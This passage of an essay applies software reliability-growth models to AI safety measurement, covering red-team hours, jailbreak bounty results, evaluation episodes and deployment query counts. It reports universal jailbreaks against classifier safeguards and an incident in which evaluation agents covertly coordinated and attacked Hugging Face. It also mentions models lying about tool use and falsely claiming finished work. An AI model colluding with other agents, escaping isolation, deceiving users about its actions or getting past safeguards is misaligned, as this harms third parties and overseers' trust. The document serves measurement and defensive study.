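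Wagner and Fischer had difficulty putting test cases on the same axis as incidents. They warn that a test case has more "time value" than an incident, so the two can't be counted one for one. Testers deliberately pick cases that are likely to fail, and each case is usually new, whereas ordinary users repeat similar actions many times. They left the size of the difference for further work. AI developers who add evaluation episodes to user queries need the same kind of conversion factor, the number of deployment queries equal to one evaluation episode.

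### Why growth should follow opportunities to fail

A simple model explains why the axis should count opportunities to fail, and also where the power law might come from. Suppose that a system contains many independent faults, and that fault $i$ surfaces at a constant rate $r_i$ per unit of exposure. The developer removes each fault as soon as it surfaces. The probability that fault $i$ is still present after exposure $s$ is $e^{-r_i s}$, and while present it contributes $r_i$ to the failure intensity. Adding up the faults gives the expected intensity:

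$$\lambda(s) = \sum_i r_i e^{-r_i s}$$

If every fault has the same rate, this is a single exponential decline. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) shows that several classic models, including Musa's basic one, have this form. Real faults seem to differ enormously in how often they surface, which makes the decline much more gradual. The next table uses invented faults whose number roughly triples each time their rate falls tenfold. The last three columns give the expected failures per 1,000 units of exposure.

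| Faults at the start | Each surfaces once per | At the start | After 100 units | After 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 units | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 units | 100 | 37 | 0 |
| 30 | 1,000 units | 30 | 27 | 11 |
| 100 | 10,000 units | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 300 | 100,000 units | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All 443 | | 443 | 77 | 23 |

The intensity falls by 70% between 100 and 1,000 units, and by another 72% between 1,000 and 10,000. A power law requires equal ratios for equal multiples of exposure. At any point, most of the frequent faults are gone and almost all the rare ones remain, so most of the decline comes from faults whose typical waiting time is close to the exposure so far.

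With a smooth spread of rates, the result can be exact. Let the number of faults with rates between $r$ and $r + dr$ be $C r^{-1-b}\,dr$, with $b$ between 0 and 1. The sum becomes an integral:

$$\lambda(s) = \int_0^\infty r e^{-rs}\, C r^{-1-b}\,dr = C\,\Gamma(1-b)\,s^{b-1}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which contributes only a constant. The intensity has the same form as Duane's, with growth slope $1-b$. In this model $b$ describes how the fault rates are spread, with $10^b$ times as many faults for each tenfold fall in rate. A developer who fixes every fault immediately can therefore still have a low slope if the system has many rare faults. With a limited range of rates, the power law is only approximate, and it no longer holds once testing starts to exhaust the rarest faults.

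Data from Siemens suggest a spread at the edge of this range. Wagner and Fischer ranked faults by failure rate and found that each rate was a fixed fraction of the one before, between 0.92 and 0.96 depending on the project. Each tenfold band of failure rates then contains the same number of faults, which corresponds to $b$ close to 0. The intensity therefore falls roughly as $1/s$, and each doubling of incidents brings a fixed number of further failures, from about 8 for a fraction of 0.92 to about 17 for 0.96.

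All these versions depend on $r_i$ staying constant per unit of exposure. On a calendar axis, a fault's daily rate doubles when traffic doubles, so the exponentials no longer apply. A sum of decaying exponentials always falls, at a slowing rate, and Sofer and Miller based a general growth model on this shape. If the intensity rises at first, as in an S-shaped record, the axis may be miscounting opportunities, or the faults may not be independent.

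A conversion factor is also hard to find under this model, because one red-team hour equals a fixed number of queries only if every fault's rate per hour is the same multiple of its rate per query. For example, a fault that gives wrong drug doses might surface once per 100,000 queries and once per 100 red-team hours, while a fault that lets attackers bypass a safeguard might surface once per 100 million queries and once per 10 red-team hours. One hour would then equal 1,000 queries for the dosing fault and 10 million for the safeguard fault. Any single factor is an average over faults, and it changes as the developer removes some of them.

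Reviewers also have to notice a fault before anyone can remove it. If they notice a fraction $q$ of failures, each fault's chance of remaining becomes $e^{-q r_i s}$. A constant $q$ rescales the axis by a fixed factor, which doesn't change the growth slope. If $q$ falls because traffic grows faster than the review team, each additional query contributes less to improvement.

### What retraining breaks

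The classic models assume perfect repairs. In the versions Pai describes, developers remove faults instantly and add no new ones. This assumption is doubtful even for ordinary software. Wagner and Fischer assume an infinite supply of faults partly because a repair can fail or introduce another fault.

Retraining a language model departs further from the assumption, because it can change behaviour anywhere. A correction aimed at fault $i$ may raise or lower the surfacing rates of many other faults and create new ones. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites research that found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

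Suppose a developer removes faults that cause 20 failures per million queries, but retraining adds faults that cause 15. The failure rate drops by only 5 per million, even though the log records a fix for every fault the team found. If retraining eventually adds as many failures per million as the fixes remove, the failure rate levels off no matter how much exposure accumulates.

The formula assumes that a fault is removed when it first appears, but a frozen model keeps its faults until the next release, so one fault can cause thousands of counted failures before then. If nothing else changes, the failure intensity stays flat within a generation and shifts at each release. A smooth growth curve drawn through several generations therefore approximates a series of steps, and the fault model supports it only to the extent that retraining mostly removes the faults it targets. A developer could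 investigate whether it does by rerunning old tests on each new generation.

### Finding faults and estimating reliability

Zhao distinguishes two purposes of testing that are easily mixed up in an exposure axis. Debug testing looks for informative failures so that developers can correct their causes, and it favours difficult or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing treats the system as if it were already in use and estimates how often it will fail. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, where an instructor repeats the manoeuvres a learner finds hard, and acceptance testing to a driving examination.

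The number of bug reports a team closes can be a poor measure of how much it has improved reliability. Edward Adams studied nine large IBM software products in 1984, and about a third of the faults belonged to a class that, on average, caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

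For the same reason, the number of distinct faults that red-teamers find is a poor measure of how reliable a model is for ordinary users, though it may still matter a great deal for security. Zhao points out that attackers adapt to defences and choose their inputs accordingly, so the risk they pose needn't follow the pattern of normal use.

How reliable a model is for ordinary users depends on who those users are. Zhao cites results in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If those scores were success rates for two kinds of task, a user with 80% of the first kind would see failures in 16% of tasks, while a user of the same model with the opposite mix would see failures in 38%. A growth curve can also move because the mix of tasks shifts between generations.

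The chance of completing a given number of tasks without failure, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* uses as its definition of reliability, likewise depends on the operational profile. If tasks are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the reliability over $n$ tasks is

$$R(n) = (1-p)^n$$

A model that fails one task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. The definition assumes each task starts in a fresh session. It doesn't cover agents that carry memory or the results of earlier actions from one task to the next, because an early mistake can then cause several later failures.

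One set of tests can serve both purposes if the analyst corrects for how testers chose the cases. Suppose 500 tests cover a risky category that makes up 1% of real use, and 50 of them fail. Another 500 cover everything else, and 5 fail. The raw failure rate is 5.5%, but weighting each category by its share of use gives 1.1%. Zhao warns that weighting can't make up for kinds of use that nobody tested. Weighting also requires a record of how testers selected the cases, which they may not keep in an informal red-teaming exercise.

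### Five tests for an exposure axis

The lifetime theory, the experience with software and the fault model together suggest five tests for a proposed axis.

1. A frozen model should fail at a constant rate per unit. An analyst can check this by dividing a frozen model's record into halves of equal exposure and comparing the counts. Out of 100 independent failures, a split of 60 to 40 or worse would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Rates can vary within one deployment, so a longer record from several periods gives a better check.

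2. A unit should mean the same thing in every generation. If an evaluation episode is a short question for the first model and a day-long programming job for the fourth, adding the episodes together combines two different measures. The rate could be constant within each generation and the curve across them still be meaningless.

3. The unit should match the claim. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support model that a company will accept only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure. The exposure for that claim is conversations, with a rule for when each one begins and ends. Counting individual responses would answer a different question, because one dispute can take many turns.

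4. Someone outside the team should be able to audit the count. Server logs can support an exact total of requests, whereas an estimate based on licences sold depends on assumptions about how much each customer uses the product. Red-team hours need a written rule on whether preparation, waiting and report-writing count.

5. The failures should come from the same exposure as the units on the axis. If reviewers examine only a sample of conversations, the denominator for the failures they find is that sample, or the full total after a correction for how they chose it. Failures that red-teamers found belong with red-team exposure, even when the same faults later appear in deployment.

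## Red-team hours and evaluation episodes

Red-team hours seem like the nearest AI equivalent of hours on a test stand, because testers spend them trying to trigger failures and can log each one. This deliberate search for failures makes the hours better evidence of how well a model resists attack than of how reliably it serves ordinary users. Even for resistance to attack, hours are an imprecise measure, because the amount of testing done in an hour can vary widely.

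### What an hour of red-teaming contains

The failure red-teamers count most often is a jailbreak, an input or strategy that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons, and is much harder to find than one that works on a single question.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how long participants in a bounty programme took to break several versions of the safeguards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The participants reported their own hours, so one tester might include an evening spent reading about past attacks, while another might leave a script running overnight and log nothing.

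The result also depends on who does the testing. For one of the versions, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single jailbreak that gets the model to answer every target question in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort. An analyst who counts only the bounty programme will record none. Adding the experts' successes without their hours would overstate the failure rate.

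Automation can change the rate per hour even when the model stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a jailbreak. A tester who makes 80 attempts an hour by hand will find one every 1,250 hours on average, and a tester whose script makes 800 will find one every 125 hours. If the next generation is twice as hard to break per attempt but its testers have the script, jailbreaks per hour will rise fivefold. (Scripted attempts may be less inventive, which would make the increase smaller.)

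Shared knowledge has a similar effect. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, other testers can reproduce it in minutes, and their logs don't include the time it took to discover.

### Time to the first jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured expert time directly. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert attacked two leading systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first system and over 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. Each jailbreak made the system comply with a high proportion of requests it had been trained to refuse, and the two worked about equally well.

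The expert broke the first system by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time someone else spent discovering the vulnerability. The comparison is still fair for a defender, because real attackers can look up known attacks too, but it doesn't show that developing a new attack had become 40 times harder.

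All the requests concerned biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended domains. Progress in other domains was much more limited. AISI found that jailbreaking the same model took far more expert time for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Even for biological misuse, the time required differed greatly between two recent systems from different providers. Open-weight models took very little time to jailbreak because anyone can download their parameters and remove the safeguards. AISI warns that progress "can seem rapid or very muted" depending on the systems and categories measured. A single curve in red-team hours would combine these categories, and its slope would depend on how testers divided their time among them.

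AISI reports times to first success, but a growth curve requires a failure intensity. If jailbreaks arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, that rate is the intensity, the chance of finding none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the average wait is $1/\lambda$. But a single observed wait estimates the average poorly. One success after 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one jailbreak every 2 hours to one every 280 hours.

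Comparing two rates, each estimated from a single wait, increases the uncertainty. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the ratio between AISI's two rates runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The time real attacks take may vary less than this assumption implies, since an expert makes progress and the chance of success probably rises with time spent. The interval would then be narrower, but there would be no constant rate to estimate.

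Stopping at the first success also fixes the number of failures in advance. If a developer tests four generations this way, the cumulative count will be 1, 2, 3 and 4 however good the models are, so any improvement can show up only in the hours.

To estimate a failure intensity, a test needs several people working independently on a frozen model, with the same starting knowledge and a fixed allowance of hours. They should keep going after a success and count distinct weaknesses, because variations on a jailbreak are usually easy to find once the first one works. The hours of people who find nothing have to go into the denominator as well. The estimate is then

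$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{jailbreaks found}}{\text{total hours spent by all testers}}$$

If testers stop at their first success, the formula still works under a constant rate, as long as it includes everyone's hours. In an invented example, ten experts have up to 20 hours each. Four succeed, after 3, 7, 11 and 16 hours, and the other six use all 20. Together they spend 157 hours, or about 39 hours per jailbreak. Averaging only the four successful times gives about 9 hours, which makes the model look about four times easier to break.

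### Hours and attempts in Anthropic's tests

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public challenge to jailbreak a Claude model protected by classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and four participants succeeded on all eight. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

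The failure rate depends on both the denominator and the definition of success:

| What counts as a failure | Number | Hours per failure | Chats per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing all eight levels | 4 | 925 | 75,000 |
| A universal or borderline universal jailbreak | 2 | 1,850 | 150,000 |
| A universal jailbreak | 1 | 3,700 | 300,000 |

Participants averaged about 80 chats an hour. If a later group averaged 160 and needed the same number of chats per jailbreak, the jailbreak rate would double per hour but stay the same per chat. A growth slope measured in hours would then differ from one measured in chats, even if both records were accurate.

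Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the challenge, so the challenge also provides a rough check on whether a frozen system fails at a constant rate per hour. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If effort had been even and the success rate constant, the chance of all four successes falling in the last two days would have been less than 1%. Effort may well have been uneven, because Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day. Participants also had eight levels to work through and presumably learned as they went, so an hour near the end was probably much more likely to produce a success than an hour on the first day.

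A chart in Anthropic's account gives 339 as the number of people who passed the first question, which suggests that the participant count excludes anyone who tried it and failed. One of the successful entrants was a team, so a rate per participant would differ from a rate per person. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic notes that a real attacker would not have such quick feedback. Participants therefore probably made more progress per hour than real attackers would.

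A record with no universal jailbreaks can establish little about a system's strength. In an earlier bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype over two months and found none. In the public challenge, on an updated system, participants found one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, 3,000 hours would still produce none about 44% of the time, so the two results don't show which system was stronger.

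Cunningham and colleagues compared later safeguards by failures per query instead of per hour, because testers had put different amounts of effort into each system. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table adds the final system's figures from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

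| Safeguards | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Reported hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 27 on average for each of four universal jailbreaks |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 100 for the one universal jailbreak |
| A cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 33 on average for each high-risk vulnerability |
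| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | over 1,700 by all testers together |

The second and third systems have the same rate per query, but Cunningham and colleagues report that high-risk vulnerabilities took less time to find in the third. The entries in the hours column don't all measure the same thing. The first three are averages over successful searches, which leave out the time of everyone who failed, while the last is the total for all testers, so the column doesn't show an improvement from 27 hours to 1,700.

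The final system's rate per query is about a quarter of the first system's, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would still produce a split at least as favourable to the second as the observed one about 25% of the time. The same comparison between the first and final systems gives about 15%. The testing conditions also changed. The first two systems protected different Claude models, and the third test used different questions and payments.

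The failure is a whole strategy, which a tester may develop over thousands of queries and can demonstrate only by getting several questions answered, so these rates per query aren't the chance that a single query will succeed. The rates are still useful for comparing systems if testers work in much the same way each time. Query counts are easier to audit than hours, but they leave out the time testers spend thinking. Recording both would at least reveal a change in how testers work, such as a sudden rise in queries per hour.

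### New tasks, repeated samples and reruns

Evaluation episodes are easy to count, but the same count can represent very different coverage. A thousand episodes could be a thousand different tasks, ten tasks run a hundred times each, or an old test suite run again on a new model.

Suppose that one query in 10,000 triggers a dangerous answer half the time and the rest are safe. A test of 1,000 different queries has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous query. Running each query 100 times would produce 100,000 episodes, but the chance of missing the problem would still be 90%.

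Repeated sampling helps expose a different kind of failure, one that occurs intermittently on the same prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where engineers raise heat or voltage to expose faults quickly. The study gave about 90 safety prompts to four older or smaller models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It sampled each prompt three times, as a typical benchmark might, and then up to 100 times.

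All four models scored well with three samples, between 0.77 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is safe. With more samples, every model had fewer prompts with no failures. Failures occurred even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's answers. Broadwater found that estimates became fairly stable after 20 to 50 samples per prompt.

Taking more samples per prompt shouldn't raise the average failure rate. One sample per prompt gives a noisy estimate, but it is correct on average. But more samples do raise the chance of seeing at least one failure on a prompt. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, that chance is 6% after three samples and 87% after 100. A developer who counts failed prompts and takes more samples with each new generation could therefore record more failures even if the model had not changed. Dividing failed runs by total runs avoids this.

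Extra samples add much less evidence about new prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports an average failure rate of 14.4% with three samples per prompt. If each run had failed independently at that rate, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures, but 81.7% had none. Differences between the four models explain very little of this gap, so a small set of prompts must have failed repeatedly.

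Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they always agree. For $K$ tasks with $n$ samples each, the variance of the estimated failure rate $\hat p$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{Kn}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Dividing $Kn$ by the term in brackets, which is the penalty for repetition, gives the number of independent, single-run tasks that would provide the same precision. Broadwater's two figures imply a $\rho$ of roughly 0.8 if failure rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities. At that value, 90 prompts sampled three times each give the same precision as about 104 independent tasks, and sampling each prompt 100 times raises this to about 112. Increasing the number of runs from 270 to 9,000 therefore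 improves precision by 8%.

This penalty applies to claims about prompts outside the test. For the 90 prompts themselves, all 9,000 runs add precision, and they may be what a developer needs to check whether a particular fix works reliably. Broadwater also cautions that even runs of the same prompt may not be fully independent, because they can share server conditions.

The definition of failure mattered a great deal in this study. Broadwater compared Gemma with GPT-OSS at temperature zero under three definitions:

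| Definition of failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The above and incoherent answers | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

GPT-OSS produced a lot of gibberish, while Gemma often failed to refuse, so comparing their failure rates depends on which outputs count as failures. A growth curve across several generations would have the same problem if the grading rule changed along the way. Broadwater multiplies such rates by query volume to estimate failures in deployment, which gives about 19,500 per 100,000 queries for Gemma under the wider definitions. That estimate applies only to queries like the test prompts, which were chosen for their safety risks and are very different from most ordinary requests.

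Developers can also run an old suite on a new generation to compare the two models on the same tasks. Differences in difficulty then can't explain a change in the results, and a failure on a task the old model handled well may reveal damage from retraining. But the rerun adds no new tasks, and the developer has probably already corrected many of the faults the suite exposed.

In an invented example, a developer runs 10,000 episodes on each of four generations. It finds 100, 10, 5 and 2 failures if it reuses one suite, and 100, 80, 70 and 60 if it writes new tasks each time. A line through the first and last points of the Duane plot has a growth slope of 0.89 for the reused suite and 0.18 for the new tasks. The higher slope mostly measures how thoroughly the developer fixed known failures. The slope from new tasks is the better guide to failures nobody has seen yet, if the new tasks come from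 the same mix each time.

A useful log would record the task, the sample number and whether an earlier generation had already faced that task. Evaluators can then count new tasks on the exposure axis, use repeated samples to estimate each task's failure rate, and use reruns to compare generations directly. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whether the task is new or old.

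### Forecasting rare failures from a small query set

Repeated samples can also help predict failures that a test never produces. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will show a specified behaviour. A query that has never produced a dangerous answer might still do so once in 10,000 tries, so knowing that probability is more informative than recording another pass.

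Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst query should have an elicitation probability of around $Q(100{,}000)$. A test with 1,000 queries can't measure this directly, so the researchers extrapolate from a pattern among the most dangerous queries in the test.

They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple rule. The logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $x$ is roughly a straight line:

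$$\ln \Pr(\psi > x) \approx c - kx$$

The researchers fit $c$ and $k$ to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share equal to $1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, $(c + \ln n)/k$. Converting that score back into a probability gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-1/k}, \qquad C = e^{-c/k}$$

This is a power law in the logarithm of the worst probability, not in the number of failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $-\ln Q$ is 12 at one query in 100 and 9 at one in 1,000. It falls by a quarter for each tenfold increase in $n$, so it will be about 6.8 at one in 10,000 and 5.1 at one in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 0.0006%, 0.012%, 0.12% and 0.6%. None of the 1,000 test queries would be likely to produce the behaviour on a single try, but by this forecast a large deployment will include queries that produce it about once in 160 attempts.

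Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and treated 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words.

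The forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, the share was 86%. The average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

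They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries produces a single answer. This is closer to what a reliability analyst needs, because many small risks can add up even if no single query is very dangerous. With elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Based on 1,000 test queries, these forecasts had an average error of 1.3 on the same logarithmic scale, against 2.5 for the simpler method.

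A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real use by sampling full answers and checking them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecast was right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received different standing instructions and answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, although a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

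The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by splitting one pool of generated queries into a test and a simulated deployment. They therefore tested extrapolation to larger numbers of similar queries, up to three orders of magnitude more. Real users may ask things the test-writers never considered, and attackers change their approach when the first attempt fails. The researchers acknowledge both problems and suggest using past traffic or a small trial release to build a more representative test.

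Each forecast also describes one frozen model. To use the method for reliability growth, a developer could draw a new sample of queries from the same source for each generation, forecast the failure risk at a fixed deployment size, and compare the forecasts. The developer could then use evaluation episodes to track rare failures without treating 1,000 episodes and 100,000 queries as equal amounts of exposure. Only a large difference between forecasts would show real improvement, because each forecast depends on just ten queries.

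The same work includes an automated red-teaming exercise in which a tester had to choose between many queries written by a cheap model and fewer written by an expensive one. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing whichever model won more often. Its accuracy rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. An automated query is evidently no more standard a unit than an hour, because its yield depends on the model that wrote it.

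### When episodes are not independent

The Crow-AMSAA model assumes that failures are independent, and so do most analyses of evaluation episodes. This assumption failed in July 2026 during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability in which each AI agent was supposed to work alone. Agents found a way to communicate, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

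METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

An analyst could count this as one failure, because there was one attack. Counting agents would give 700 failures, or 1,200 if using the board was itself a failure. All three counts are defensible, but in an evaluation of, say, 20,000 episodes, they would give failure rates of 0.005%, 3.5% and 6%.

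The 700 agents didn't fail independently. METR found that they shared a software repository, through which some noticed others' activity, and that one agent set up the board the rest later discovered. Another agent assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, 9 showed assignments that could be traced to it. A flaw in the test also contributed, because many of the agents looking for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks. A defective task can cause related failures in every episode that uses it, even if the agents never communicate.

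If an analyst treats 700 failures as independent, the usual statistical uncertainty is about 4%. The evidence much better supports treating them as one event, which leaves enormous uncertainty because a repeat of the evaluation might produce no attack at all or another involving hundreds of agents.

Counting an incident once or once per agent can reverse a growth curve. For example, three earlier generations might have had 40, 30 and 20 failures in 20,000 episodes each, and the fourth might have had 15 separate failures in 20,000 episodes, plus one incident involving 700 agents. If the incident counts once, the cumulative total is 106, and a line through the first and last points has a growth slope of 0.30, which is ordinary progress. If every agent counts, the total is 805 and the slope is −1.17, which indicates a collapse in reliability.

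Counting the incident once makes the statistics sounder, but it discards the incident's size, which matters a great deal to anyone harmed by it. A log can record both the number of incidents and the number of agents in each. It can also record how agents behaved once they had the opportunity. About 58% of those that used the board joined the attack, which is evidence of how these models behave in a group but not an estimate of how often an isolated agent would do the same.

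For agents that share tools, memory or a network, the safest unit of exposure may be the whole batch of runs that could influence one another. Tens of thousands of episodes might then count as only a handful of independent trials. If the agents were truly isolated, the episodes could be counted separately, but the developer has to verify the isolation, because the agents in this case were also meant to be isolated.

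## Deployment queries

Users, rather than evaluators, choose the tasks a model faces in deployment. Each query is a chance for the model to fail at something a person wanted, so a query count follows the operational profile without anyone having to reconstruct it. Like Musa's execution time, it leaves out idle periods, and auditors can check it against server logs.

Queries vary widely in size, which is their main weakness as an exposure measure. A request for a synonym and a request for a working website each count as one query.

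### What a query contains

Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, explains that each prompt counts as one "message" in OpenAI's usage data. The same traffic could also be counted in much larger or smaller units, and the content of each unit can change from one model generation to the next.

| Unit | What it counts | What can change between generations |
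|---|---|---|
| Turn | One user message and the model's response | The response may grow from a sentence to hours of work |
| Conversation | All the turns in one exchange | Users may hold longer conversations |
| Task | One goal, from request to result | Users may set larger goals |
| Token | A short piece of text that the model reads or writes | The model may reason at greater length before the same answer |
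| Tool call | One use of a search engine, file system or other program | Calls may shift from reading files to deleting them |
| Agent-hour | One hour of a model working on its own | A faster model does more in an hour |

Larger units give the model more chances to fail. If turns fail independently at a rate of 10 per 100,000, about 50 in 100,000 conversations of 5 turns will contain a failure, and about 200 in 100,000 conversations of 20 turns. In contrast, using more tokens can lower the failure rate per token without helping users. A new model that uses twice as many tokens to reach the same answers has half as many failures per token.

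The largest change of this kind is the move from chat to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tool call in 100,000 does something the user didn't authorise. A chat query involves 2 tool calls on average, and an agent task involves 200. All of the first generation's queries are chat queries, while a tenth of the second generation's are agent tasks.

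| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10 million | 10 million |
| Tool calls | 20 million | 218 million |
| Failures | 200 | 2,180 |
| Failures per million queries | 20 | 218 |
| Failures per million tool calls | 10 | 10 |

A line through the two cumulative points has a growth slope of −2.57 when exposure is measured in queries and 0 when it is measured in tool calls. The 200 calls per task are realistic, since OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls.

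Both slopes are arithmetically correct. A manager forecasting incidents from next month's queries should care about the elevenfold rise. Users may be no worse off, though. If one agent task does the work of 100 chats, they get the same work done with the same number of failures.

Tool calls are a good denominator for the rate of unauthorised actions because each call is an opportunity for one. They are a poor denominator for false statements, which a model can make without using any tools. A developer can log turns, tasks and tool calls for the same traffic and calculate the rate of each kind of failure using the unit in which it arises.

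### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Some of the most detailed public measurements of failures per turn come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast a model's failure rates before its release. They picked user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model respond to the remaining conversation, called the prefix.

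Another language model graded each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, ranging from hateful content to false claims of having finished work. After release, the researchers applied the same grading to real responses, so they could compare forecast and outcome in the same unit, failures per 100,000 assistant turns.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The study excludes business accounts, the Codex coding agent, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

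The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

In one comparison, Williams and colleagues tested their predictions against ones based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between generations, their predictions got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for those based on the challenging prompts.

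Five cases account for the difference, and three concern extremist content. Every model had passed every challenging prompt on extremism, so the prompts couldn't show which model was worse, even though the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. The simulation's advantage is much smaller over all 27 comparisons, where it was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

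For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored no better on average than an even simpler forecast, the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but only 3 of the 9 steadier ones. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so the method will often miss smaller changes.

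The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.2 did this 11.0 times per 100,000 turns. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by 85% to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2. The simulation was much more accurate for lying about tools. That rate rose from 65.0 to 206.8, and the forecast was 198.2.

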